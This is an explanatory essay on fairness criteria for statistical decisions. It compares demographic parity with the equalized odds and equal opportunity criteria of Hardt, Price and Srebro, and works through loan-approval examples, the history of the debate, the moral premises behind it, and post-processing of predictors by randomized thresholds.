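# Equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity: why it was proposed, how strict it is, and whether the real outcome can justify group differences

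## Demographic parity and the concepts behind the dispute

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, is a standard of fairness for decisions based on statistical prediction, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. A decision rule satisfies it by selecting the same share of every group, where groups are defined by race, sex or another characteristic on which law or common morality forbids discrimination. It was among the first standards that computer scientists took up when they began to work on discrimination around 2009. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed replacing it with equalized odds, which compares the groups only among people with the same actual outcome. The two standards diverge when the groups differ in that outcome, for instance when one group repays its loans more often than another, and the dispute is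 largely about what such a difference means.

### Predictors, outcomes and error rates

A bank deciding on loan applications knows some facts about each applicant (income, debts, payment history), which the field calls features, but it does not know whether the applicant will repay. That unknown fact is the outcome, Y, with Y = 1 for an applicant who repays and Y = 0 for one who does not. A predictor is a rule that uses the features to guess the outcome, and this guess is the prediction, Ŷ. The predictor usually computes a score, R, which should rise with the chance of repayment, and then compares it with a threshold. The bank approves applicants who score above the threshold and rejects the rest.

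Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, explain why this form is so common. If the score is the true probability of repayment given the features, the best possible decision rule is generally a threshold on it. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both are equally bad, it is one half. In their lending example, a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns, which works out to a threshold of six sevenths, or about an 86% probability of repayment.

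The protected attribute, A, is the group characteristic at issue. Suppose it divides the bank's applicants into two groups, P and Q, of 100 people each, and that 60 people in P would repay but only 30 in Q would. These shares, 60% and 30%, are the groups' base rates, which don't depend on the predictor the bank uses. Suppose the bank uses an imperfect predictor with the following results.

| | Group P | Group Q |
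|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay (base rate) | 60 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 21 |
| Approved, would not repay | 10 | 7 |
| Selection rate | 58% | 28% |
| True positive rate | 48 of 60 = 80% | 21 of 30 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 40 = 25% | 7 of 70 = 10% |

The selection rate counts approvals among everybody in the group. The true positive rate counts them only among the people who would repay, and the false positive rate only among the people who would not. ("Positive" here always means repayment or approval. Work on loan defaults often labels the default as the positive outcome, which inverts the meaning of the error rates, and Barocas and colleagues warn that this is a frequent source of confusion.)

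A simple identity ties the four rates together, and Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, build their whole analysis on it:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

For group Q, that gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. A gap in selection rates therefore combines differences in the groups' makeup with differences in how similar people in each group are treated. If the bank changed its predictor so that repayers and non-repayers in Q were selected at the same rates as in P, 80% and 25%, Q's selection rate would rise from 28% to 41.5%. It would still be below P's 58% because Q has a smaller share of repayers.

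### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not prevent a predictor from discriminating, because the other features usually reveal the attribute. This approach, the first that occurs to most people, is called fairness through unawareness, or blindness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "redundant encodings" for features that reveal the attribute. The best-known example is redlining, in which lenders refuse service to certain neighborhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of color. A lender can do this without asking about race, because addresses indicate it well enough.

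No single feature has to be a strong clue to group membership. Barocas and colleagues mention visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One visit is nearly useless for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many such clues, which can be combined. If the averages of two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of a set of independent, normally distributed features, one feature lets an observer guess a person's group correctly 54% of the time. With 100 features the figure is 84%, and with 400 it is about 98%. If group membership helps to predict the outcome, a learning algorithm with that much data can recover it from the remaining features, and the new predictor may behave almost exactly like the old one.

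Also deleting the features that reveal the protected attribute is a poor solution, because those features can carry legitimate information. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) give the example of a postal code, which carries information about race but also about neighborhood property prices, which a lender can legitimately use. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) found on real data that deleting the protected attribute did not always remove the difference in how the predictor treated the groups.

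### Equal selection rates, and independence

If policing the inputs fails, one can look at the outputs instead. In its simplest form, demographic parity is the condition

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = P) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = Q),

where Pr stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given". In words, the selection rates are equal. The bank's predictor fails with 58% against 28%. It would pass if it approved 45 applicants from each group, or 10 from each, or everybody.

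Equal selection rates also mean that decision and group are statistically independent (Ŷ ⊥ A), so knowing one gives no information about the other. Half of the bank's applicants come from P, so under parity half of the approved applicants would too. Instead, 58 of the 86 approved applicants do, so learning that an applicant got the loan raises the probability that they come from P from 50% to about 67%.

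Demographic parity can be stated as independence, which applies to any number of groups and to the score itself (R ⊥ A). This is a strong requirement for a score because the entire distribution of scores must be the same in each group. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) mentions a weaker version that equates only the average and possibly the variance. Equal averages do not guarantee equal selection rates, because a high threshold will select a larger share of a group whose scores are more spread out. Full independence guarantees equal selection rates at any threshold the groups share, but using a different threshold for each group can make the rates unequal.

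Few predictors built for accuracy satisfy the condition exactly, so practitioners measure how far off they are. For the bank, the difference is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 0.48 (28 divided by 58). *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, lists both measures and repeats the advice that ratios are harder to interpret, although the "four-fifths rule" of American employment practice uses a ratio.

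### From test theory to data mining

These ideas had precedents before 2009. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 put American admission and employment tests under scrutiny, and how testing researchers then spent roughly a decade on mathematical definitions of a fair test. In 1971 Richard Darlington set out four definitions, one of which requires zero correlation between test score and group membership. For a yes-or-no decision, this is demographic parity. For a score, it is a weaker version that requires only that groups have equal average scores. Darlington did not discuss this definition at length. The research stopped soon after 1976 without agreement on which definition was right, and machine learning researchers later rediscovered much of it.

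Data mining researchers had already begun to study discrimination when Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) presented *Building classifiers with independency constraints* at a workshop in Miami in December 2009. The paper starts from training data with an unwanted dependence on a binary attribute, and the task is to find an accurate model whose predictions are independent of that attribute. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (Calders and Verwer, 2010) did this for naive Bayes, a simple and popular type of predictor. By 2011 Kamiran and Calders had a few methods and an explicit measure of discrimination, the difference between the two groups' selection rates. In their illustration, an employer accepts four of five men and two of five women, so the discrimination is 40%, regardless of the applicants' degrees or the jobs they applied for.

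One of their methods, which they call massaging, changes outcome labels in the training data. The number of records to change in each group is the discrimination times the product of the two group sizes, divided by the total number of records. With the loan data that is 0.3 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15. The analyst relabels 15 non-repayers from Q as repayers and 15 repayers from P as non-repayers, starting with borderline cases, and then trains a predictor on the changed data, where both groups repay at 45%. Reweighing is less intrusive because it leaves the records unchanged. It counts each repayer from Q 1.5 times and each repayer from P 0.75 times, with matching weights for the non-repayers, which also brings both groups to 45%.

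The authors proved that even a perfect predictor, one that always equals the outcome, must lose accuracy in proportion to the discrimination removed from it. For the bank, the theorem gives a loss of 15 percentage points, because any rule that selects from P and Q at equal rates must misjudge at least 30 of the 200 applicants.

### Why anyone would pay that price

A model's accuracy measures how well its predictions match recorded outcomes, but those outcomes can be biased. Kamiran and Calders imagine an employment bureau that wants to learn from its past placements, in which companies systematically favored white men for senior positions. A model trained on these placements would score well on accuracy because it reproduced the favoritism. When the recorded outcomes come from a biased process, they write, insisting on high accuracy "may be debatable". Demographic parity avoids this problem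 because checking it requires only the decisions and the group memberships. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it when flawed or biased measurement has made the recorded outcome untrustworthy.

Often there is no record of the real outcome for people who were rejected. A bank does not learn whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of applicants it did not hire. Full error rates cannot be computed without those facts, but selection rates require only counting who was selected. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research center of the Dutch justice ministry, think this is why demographic parity is so widely used in practice and in legal frameworks. Dutch investigators have used it to check whether students were entitled to their government grants and to study the overrepresentation of minorities in criminal justice. The Netherlands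 Institute for Human Rights requires a test of this kind when assessing profiling. The Dutch version checks whether a group's share of the people selected equals its share of the population, which is mathematically equivalent to checking for equal selection rates.

Demographic parity had other attractions. Dwork and colleagues thought it inadequate as a definition of fairness, but granted that it neutralizes redundant encodings, which deleting the protected attribute does not. Some of its supporters hold that all groups have an equal claim to what is being distributed. Barocas and colleagues add a "more mundane reason" for its prevalence, which is that it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically. This convenience probably explains more of its prevalence than the moral arguments in the papers would suggest.

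Demographic parity does not require assuming that past outcomes were fair, but an argument for imposing it still needs some premise about the groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, trace the usual premise to an earlier framework with two opposed worldviews. Under "We're All Equal", the groups do not differ in the quality that matters, so any difference in the data comes from measuring it badly. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the data are a good guide to that quality and the differences are real. *Privilege Scores* (2025) makes a related distinction between methods that balance error rates, which rest on the assumption that the status quo is neutral, meaning free of real-world discrimination, and others that are designed to correct it.

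Besides the biased employment records, Kamiran and Calders describe a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss. Family support affects the risk and may correlate with ethnicity, so a model that uses ethnicity as a stand-in predicts repayment better. They still call the practice ethically and legally unacceptable, even though the recorded outcomes are accurate. From the beginning, then, parity was used both to correct for bad records and to forbid lenders to act on real differences, and an argument for one use does not necessarily support the other.

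In the same year, two of the same researchers conceded that some group differences should be allowed to remain. Žliobaitė and colleagues describe a hypothetical university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Medicine admits 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, without regard to sex, but 800 of the women apply to medicine and 800 of the men to computer science. As a result, the university admits 36% of the men and 24% of the women. Equalizing these rates would mean treating men worse than women who applied to the same program, so the researchers propose removing only the part of a gap that no legitimate factor explains. They leave it to the law or to experts in the field to decide which factors are legitimate, and say that this cannot be determined from the data.

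Repayment looks like the best candidate for such a factor, since it is what the bank is trying to predict. A perfect predictor would approve 60 applicants from P and 30 from Q, which would violate demographic parity. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) sees little reason to rule out such a predictor when the dependence between outcome and group is "unobjectionable". But people dispute whether it is unobjectionable, and so whether a fair decision may differ between groups when the outcome does. The figures of 60 and 30 may accurately reflect what the applicants would do, under conditions for which nobody owes them redress. Or the records may be wrong, or an earlier injustice may have left the people in Q less able to repay.

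## 2012 to 2016: the arguments against demographic parity

Dwork and colleagues argued in a November 2011 manuscript, presented at a conference in 2012, that a decision can satisfy demographic parity and still be "blatantly unfair" to individuals. Data mining researchers were then still working out how to make predictors satisfy parity. Hardt, one of the manuscript's five authors, reviewed the case against parity again in 2016 with Price and Srebro. They summarized it as two objections, that parity allows plainly unfair decisions and that it forbids a perfectly accurate one.

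### Equal rates and unfair treatment

In one of the 2012 paper's three examples, called "reduced utility", an organization wants the most talented students from two groups. In the first group, the most talented go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance. In the second, the reverse is true. An organization that knows only the second group's customs may recruit finance students from both. It can take the same share of each group and still miss the most talented students in the first. Dwork and colleagues trace the error to ignoring group membership, so deleting the protected attribute would not prevent it.

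In the "self-fulfilling prophecy," a decision maker maliciously picks unqualified members of the protected group, waits for them to fail, and then cites their record as a reason not to waste resources on the group. Dwork and colleagues call this senseless, but parity does not rule it out. They had also heard of a milder form in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether it invites the best ones. In an appendix, they add that the same thing can happen by accident when a seller picks members of the group at random instead of looking for the qualified ones.

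"Subset targeting" is possible because parity can hold for a whole group without holding for its parts. Suppose an advertiser must show an advertisement to equal shares of HIV-positive and HIV-negative people, but cares mainly about people who have AIDS. It can show the advertisement to most of them and to few of the other HIV-positive people, and the overall shares will still match. Any criterion that compares only the averages of whole groups has this problem, including equalized odds.

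### Similar treatment for similar people

Dwork and colleagues proposed comparing individuals instead: two people who are similar with respect to the task should get similar treatment. To make this exact, they assume a similarity metric, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike in everything relevant to the task to 1 for people who are entirely different. They also let the decision maker use chance, so that each applicant has a probability of approval. For a yes-or-no decision, the requirement is

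|Pr(approve x) − Pr(approve y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart and the bank approves one of them with a probability of 0.80, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.75 and 0.85. Within these limits the bank can pursue its own interests. Finding the permitted rule that costs it least is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

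The condition prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy, because a qualified member of the protected group is close to qualified people outside it and so must have nearly the same chance of selection. It does not guarantee parity. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap in selection rates it allows equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group must be moved to make it match the other. Suppose a metric puts all repayers at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from all non-repayers. Turning group P, with 60% repayers, into a copy of group Q, with 30%, means moving 30% of its members by a distance of 1. The earthmover distance is 0.3, so the bank's selection rates may differ by up to 30 percentage points.

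Dwork and colleagues did not abandon parity even when groups are that far apart. They describe a lender with two loan advertisements, one offering better terms, and a protected group that makes up a tenth of the population. Nine tenths of this group have low credit scores, compared with one tenth of everyone else. If the lender only has to treat similar people similarly, most of the group sees the worse offer. A hostile lender could then replace that offer with an insulting message, which would drive away most of the protected group and few other customers. But if the lender must also satisfy parity, it has little choice except to treat everyone identically.

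Their solution, "fair affirmative action", keeps parity between the groups and similar treatment for similar people within each group. It relaxes only the requirement to treat similar people from different groups similarly. The method pairs members of the protected group with people outside it, keeping the total distance between them as small as possible, and gives each member the treatment their counterpart receives. Dwork and colleagues also mention adjusting the metric itself, which they think may miss potential that unequal access to resources has left undeveloped.

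All of this depends on a metric of how similar two people are, which "Fairness Through Awareness" does not supply. The paper expects a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organization to propose it, and says it should be public and open to revision. It acknowledges that justifying the availability of such a metric is among the most challenging parts of the framework. Comparisons between people from different groups matter most in a dispute about discrimination, but the paper suggests that these might require human insight and knowledge of the field, while machine learning could help measure distances within a group.

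In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) agreed that a standard of fairness must fit the task, but objected that a suitable similarity metric can be difficult to find. A bank, for instance, would have to decide how similar an applicant with a high income and large debts is to one with a low income and no debts. Hardt and colleagues instead used the outcome, so that two people who would both repay count as alike, whatever their features. This is much easier to apply, because the training data already contain the outcome. But choosing the outcome then implicitly decides who counts as alike, a judgment the 2012 paper proposed opening to public debate.

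### Careful selection in one group, random selection in the other

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues condensed the earlier examples into one objection, that a rule can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages accepted match. A shorter version of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, published for that year's NeurIPS machine learning conference, replaces the unqualified applicants with "random individuals". Random selection is more likely, since a decision maker would need good information to pick only unqualified people.

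Suppose the bank knows group P well and picks 40 applicants who will all repay. It knows little about Q, so it picks 40 of the 100 applicants there at random. Both selection rates are 40%, so parity holds. But only 30% of the people in Q would repay, so about 12 of the 40 do and 28 default. A repayer from P had a 67% chance of getting a loan (40 of 60), while a repayer from Q had a 40% chance (12 of 30), the same as a non-repayer from Q. Among the loans made, the repayment rate is 100% for P and 30% for Q. The base rates differ by only 30 percentage points, but a predictor trained on these loans could learn a gap of 70.

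Hardt had already made this charge in the blog post *approaching fairness* (September 2016). His example is a luxury hotel chain that offers a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to an equal share of less affluent black people, who are not. He anticipated the reply that no advertiser wants to lose potential customers, and answered that the pattern can arise without intent when there is less training data about a minority. The advertiser then knows whom to target in the majority but is practically guessing in the minority. Hardt, Price and Srebro call this problem "accuracy disparity" in *Supervised Learning Without Discrimination* (2016), the slides for their conference talk.

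The example proves that parity is not sufficient for fairness, but it leaves open whether parity is necessary, because a regulator could demand both parity and equal care. If the bank could identify every repayer and had to approve 45 applicants from each group, it would approve 45 repayers from P, and all 30 repayers and 15 others from Q. It would then satisfy parity while choosing carefully in both groups. Fair affirmative action also combines parity with a rule about treatment within each group, so the researchers who first raised the objection did not think it ruled out parity as one requirement among several. A claim that fairness requires parity would need its own moral argument, and Hertweck and colleagues note that people who want to enforce parity rarely offer a philosophical one.

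The objection about careless selection assumes only that some applicants in Q are better risks than others. That can be true even if the repayment records contain errors, and even if an injustice caused the gap between the groups.

### The perfect-predictor argument

Hardt and colleagues argue that a decision can be fair without satisfying demographic parity. Their example is a perfect predictor, which violates parity whenever base rates differ between groups.

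If 60 applicants in P and 30 in Q would repay, but the bank must approve 45 from each group, it has to refuse 15 people in P who would repay and accept 15 in Q who would default. The table compares this with other equal approval rates, assuming the bank can tell who will repay. A repaid loan earns one unit of profit and a default costs six, as in the earlier lending example.

| Rule | Approved, P | Approved, Q | Repayers refused | Non-repayers approved | Profit |
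|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Parity at 30 each | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Parity at 45 each | 45 | 45 | 15 | 15 | −15 |
| Parity at 60 each | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 | −90 |

The bank's choice of approval rate determines who receives the wrong decisions. With these stakes, a profit-maximizing bank under parity would approve 30 applicants from each group. Nobody in Q would gain a loan, and 30 people in P who would have repaid would lose theirs.

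The argument can be set out as follows:

1. In many prediction tasks, the outcome correlates with the protected attribute, so the base rates differ.
2. A perfect predictor selects each group at its base rate.
3. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so in these tasks it forbids the perfect predictor.
4. The perfect predictor is not discriminatory, because it represents the actual outcome. *(The moral premise.)*
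5. Therefore parity forbids some decisions that are not discriminatory, and a decision can be free of discrimination without satisfying it.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, premises 2 and 3 are matters of definition and arithmetic, and premise 4 is the moral claim. In the full manuscript, dated October 11, 2016, Hardt and colleagues write that the perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome".

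The conference version does not contain that clause. In it, Hardt and colleagues write that parity "often cripples the utility that we might hope to achieve", that it would not allow a lender to give loans to exactly the people who won't default, and that the loss can be substantial. They probably had not changed their minds, since they urge readers of the conference version to consult the "updated and expanded" manuscript instead, and Hardt's September blog post already had a similar clause.

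Still, the two versions support different conclusions. Without premise 4, the argument proves only that parity involves some loss, which supporters such as Kamiran and Calders already accepted. With premise 4, it proves that this loss brings no benefit, at least for the perfect predictor. Hardt draws this stronger conclusion in *approaching fairness*, writing that the loss can be substantial "for no good reason".

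Later researchers repeated the point about utility, but some kept using parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) says that parity may cripple utility when base rates differ, and calls this unsurprising. It also lists ten works that adopted parity as their default definition of fairness, three of them from 2018 or 2019.

Hardt and colleagues tried to measure how much efficiency is lost to parity in practice, using American credit scores. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) treats lost efficiency as one of two standard objections to parity, the other being that it is not meritocratic. It cites Holzer and Neumark, who drew on several studies of affirmative action and concluded that the empirical case against it on efficiency grounds "is weak at best". Their conclusion is compatible with the table above, which compares parity with perfect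 prediction. Real employers and lenders predict much less well, and where selection is largely guesswork, equalizing the rates may reduce efficiency only slightly. But affirmative action programs seldom impose exact parity, so this evidence does not show that parity itself has such a small effect.

### How far the moral premise reaches

Premise 4 is more plausible in some settings than in others. In his September post, Hardt argues for it in advertising. He writes that a perfect predictor there "reflects actual purchase intent", and that a difference between groups is not concerning in itself because "interests naturally vary from one group to another". If one group buys more fishing rods, there is little wrong with showing it more advertisements for them.

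The following month, in a Google research blog post titled *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, Hardt (2016) gave the example of heart failure, which is substantially more common in men than in women. A diagnostic tool that had to flag equal shares of both sexes would miss sick men or alarm healthy women, and it is hard to see whom that would benefit. A correct diagnosis is also in the patient's interest whether it is positive or negative, unlike a correct prediction that someone will default on a loan.

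The October manuscript applies the same reasoning to loans. Differing interests do not explain why one group defaults more often than another, and the manuscript offers no other explanation. The only remaining reason to say the perfect predictor is not discriminatory is that it matches the actual outcome.

That reason works for a narrow sense of "discriminatory". A perfect predictor makes no mistakes, so it never refuses a repayer from Q while approving one from P, and it adds no disparity beyond the one in the outcome. But lending on that basis may still be unfair, because earlier discrimination may have affected who is able to repay. Somebody could therefore accept premise 4 in the narrow sense and still want parity. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, finds the two papers' case against parity "rather weak". The premise also assumes that the data record the outcome correctly. A predictor that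 reproduces faulty records does not perfectly predict what people do, and Hardt and colleagues themselves warn in their conclusions that measurement of the outcome may be unreliable or biased.

The objection can also be about fairness rather than the bank's profit. Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive guide to the 2016 paper, gives an example where parity leaves fewer qualified people with loans in one group than in the other. With 45 approvals from each group, the bank in the table approves all of the repayers in Q but only 75% of those in P. The 15 repayers it refuses would have got loans if they had belonged to Q. This is a better objection than lost profit because it identifies people with a grievance. But it assumes that being able to repay gives someone a claim to a loan, so, like premise 4, it uses the outcome as a moral standard.

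### Too strong and too weak

Hardt writes in *approaching fairness* that parity is "both too strong and too weak", and he infers that researchers cannot repair it by making it stricter or looser. Any stricter condition would still forbid the perfect predictor, and any looser one would still allow careless selection. The four-fifths rule, for example, is looser because it allows one group's selection rate to be as low as 80% of the other's. The bank's perfect predictor still fails this rule, with a ratio of 0.5, while the bank that chose at random in Q passes with a ratio of 1.

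He granted that parity is "not unreasonable" for some applications, though he thought the case for it would be subtle. He mainly criticized papers that adopt it as a general measure of fairness. He wanted a general measure to accept the perfect predictor and reject a predictor that selects at random in only one of the groups. Selection rates alone cannot distinguish these cases from others with the same rates, so the measure has to take the outcome into account.

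## October 2016: the equalized odds criterion and how a predictor is made to meet it

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in October 2016, requires a predictor to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. For the bank, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in P as in Q, and applicants who would default must also have the same chance in both groups. The paper also gives a procedure for adjusting a finished predictor so that it satisfies the criterion.

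### The definition

For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, equalized odds is the condition

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = P, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = Q, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0.

At y = 1, the condition requires equal true positive rates across groups, and at y = 0 it requires equal false positive rates. The general form, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, means that prediction and group are independent given the outcome. It also covers more than two groups and outcomes with many values. Demographic parity is the same condition without "given the outcome".

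The bank's original predictor fails both equations, since its true and false positive rates both differ between P and Q. The bank that chose carefully in P and at random in Q satisfies demographic parity but fails equalized odds, because repayers in P had a better chance of a loan than repayers in Q. A perfect predictor always passes, since it approves everyone who would repay and no one else, whatever their group. Hardt had wanted a general measure that gave these results.

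Some useless predictors also satisfy equalized odds. A bank that approves everybody, nobody or a random half of its applicants gives repayers the same chance of approval in both groups. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat equalized odds as a constraint and look for the predictor with the lowest expected loss among those that meet it.

Selection rates can still differ under equalized odds, and the identity that links them to base rates shows by how much:

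gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The base rates of P and Q are 30 percentage points apart. If the bank approves 60% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups, its selection rates for the two groups differ by 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 points. A lottery would produce no gap, and a perfect predictor would produce a gap of 30 points. So the better a predictor separates repayers from non-repayers, the more of the difference in outcomes appears in its decisions.

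A score R satisfies equalized odds if R ⊥ A | Y. This means that repayers in P and Q have the same distribution of scores, and so do non-repayers in P and Q. If the bank applies the same threshold to both groups, the resulting predictor also satisfies equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which keeps only the equation for y = 1:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = P, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = Q, Y = 1).

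"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also defines a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which applies only to people with the "advantaged" outcome, Y = 1, such as repaying a loan or receiving a promotion. People who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan in every group, but the rule sets no requirement for people who would default. A bank could approve a quarter of the people who would default in one group and a tenth in the other and still satisfy equal opportunity. Because equal opportunity restricts the bank less than equalized odds does, it usually allows more accurate or more profitable decisions.

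### Adjusting a finished predictor

Few predictors satisfy equalized odds when training ends. Hardt and colleagues leave the training unchanged and adjust the outputs afterwards, which is called post-processing. The adjusted decision may depend only on the original prediction, the applicant's group and chance. To work out the adjustment, the bank needs only aggregate data from past records that include outcomes. To apply it, the bank needs each new applicant's prediction and group, so it must be legally allowed to use group membership in its decisions.

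Suppose the bank has a different predictor, which approves 80% of repayers in P but 60% in Q, and 20% of non-repayers in both groups. As before, 60 of the 100 applicants in P would repay, and 30 of the 100 in Q. The predictor makes 80 correct decisions in P (48 repayers approved and 32 non-repayers refused) and 74 in Q (18 and 56), or 154 out of 200 in total.

The procedure starts by plotting each group as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. P is at (0.2, 0.8) and Q is at (0.2, 0.6). Equalized odds holds when the two points coincide. A perfect predictor would put both at (0, 1).

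The bank can move a group's point by randomizing. It keeps a predicted "yes" with some probability k and turns a predicted "no" into a "yes" with some probability s. The group's new rates are

true positive rate = k × old true positive rate + s × (1 − old true positive rate),

false positive rate = k × old false positive rate + s × (1 − old false positive rate).

With k = 1 and s = 0, the point stays where it is. If both are 0, the bank refuses everybody and the point moves to (0, 0). If both are 1, the bank approves everybody and the point moves to (1, 1). With k = 0 and s = 1, the bank reverses every prediction, which puts P at (0.8, 0.2) and Q at (0.8, 0.4). For each group, these four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, and by choosing k and s the bank can reach any point inside it but none outside.

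Each group has its own quadrilateral, and a common point must lie where the two overlap. Here Q's quadrilateral lies entirely inside P's because the predictor is less accurate for Q. The bank can therefore move P to any point that Q can reach, but it cannot move Q to P's point, (0.2, 0.8).

It remains to find the best point in the overlap. The bank has four probabilities to choose, k and s for each group, and they must satisfy two equations:

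0.8 k(P) + 0.2 s(P) = 0.6 k(Q) + 0.4 s(Q), for the true positive rates,

0.2 k(P) + 0.8 s(P) = 0.2 k(Q) + 0.8 s(Q), for the false positive rates.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the bank wants as many correct decisions as possible. There are 90 repayers and 110 non-repayers in all, so a common point gives 90 × true positive rate + 110 × (1 − false positive rate) correct decisions. The objective and constraints are linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear program, and one of the overlap's corners must be a best solution. Refusing everybody gives 110 correct decisions, approving everybody gives 90, and reversing Q's predictions gives 58. Q's original point, (0.2, 0.6), is the best, with 142.

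The bank therefore leaves its decisions in Q as they are and makes those in P less accurate. Solving the equations for P gives k = 0.733 and s = 0.067. The bank then randomly rejects about 15 of the 56 people in P whom the predictor approved, and randomly approves about 3 of the 44 whom the predictor rejected.

Under equal opportunity, the second equation no longer applies. The bank then keeps each predicted "yes" in P with probability 0.75 and never changes a "no". This also brings P's true positive rate down to 60%, but it lowers the false positive rate to 15%, so the bank makes two fewer errors.

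| | True / false positive rate, P | True / false positive rate, Q | Approved, P | Approved, Q | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictor | 80% / 20% | 60% / 20% | 56 | 32 | 154 |
| Equalized odds | 60% / 20% | 60% / 20% | 44 | 32 | 142 |
| Equal opportunity | 60% / 15% | 60% / 20% | 42 | 32 | 144 |

### The burden of uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues describe the criterion as shifting the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker, even though nobody in Q gains a loan in this example. Their argument is mainly about incentives. Without a constraint, a company may find that learning to classify a small group well isn't worth the effort. Qualified members of the group are then harmed by the company's poor predictions and can do nothing about it. Under equalized odds, those poor predictions also hurt the company, which can respond by collecting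 better data.

In the example, this incentive is strong enough to change which group the bank chooses to research. Suppose the bank can fund only one research project, which will raise the true positive rate by 10 percentage points in one group without changing the false positive rate. With no constraint, the project would gain 6 correct decisions if done for P and 3 if done for Q, because P has twice as many repayers, so the bank would choose P. Under equalized odds, a better predictor for P gains nothing, since the bank would have to randomize the improvement away. A better predictor for Q raises the common point to (0.2, 0.7) and gains 9 correct decisions, 3 in Q and 6 in P, so the bank would choose Q, even if Q were a much smaller group.

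This also qualifies the claim that the criterion becomes easier to meet as prediction improves. That is true when prediction improves in the group where it is worst. If it improves only in the other group, the gap the bank must close widens.

Until the bank acts on this incentive, repayers in P bear much of the burden. The bank now refuses 24 of them instead of 12, while Q's repayers are no better off. The bank could also satisfy equal opportunity by approving half of the applicants in Q whom the predictor rejects, which would raise Q's true positive rate to 80%. No repayer in P would then lose a loan. But the bank would lend to 42 of the 70 non-repayers in Q, and its correct decisions would fall to 132, so a bank that wants to minimize errors would prefer to refuse more people in P. Hardt and colleagues advise using post-processing only when investing in better features and more data is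 no longer an option.

### Scores, thresholds and coin flips

A score carries more information than a yes-or-no prediction, so a bank that has a score can usually do better by adjusting the threshold. As the bank lowers the threshold, it approves more repayers and more non-repayers, and the group's point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each group has its own ROC curve.

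If the two curves cross at a useful point, the bank can satisfy equalized odds by giving each group the threshold that corresponds to that point. But the curves may meet only at the ends, where the bank approves nobody or everybody, or they may cross at a point with too many errors. With three or more groups, the curves are very unlikely to all meet at a point between the ends, as Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) note in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*.

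Randomizing solves this problem too, because a mixture of two thresholds can reach points below a group's curve. Suppose the bank wants to bring P to (0.2, 0.6). A strict threshold would approve 50% of P's repayers and 5% of its non-repayers, while a lenient one would approve all the repayers and 80% of the non-repayers. If the bank randomly uses the lenient threshold 20% of the time and the strict one otherwise, it approves 60% of repayers (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100%) and 20% of non-repayers (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80%). People above the strict threshold always get a loan, people below the lenient one never do, and those in between have a 20% chance.

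The best common points lie along whichever curve is lowest, so the group for which the score works worst limits what the bank can achieve. Equal opportunity is simpler because it only requires points at the same height on the two curves. If the curves are continuous, the bank can meet it with one fixed threshold per group, without randomizing any loan decisions.

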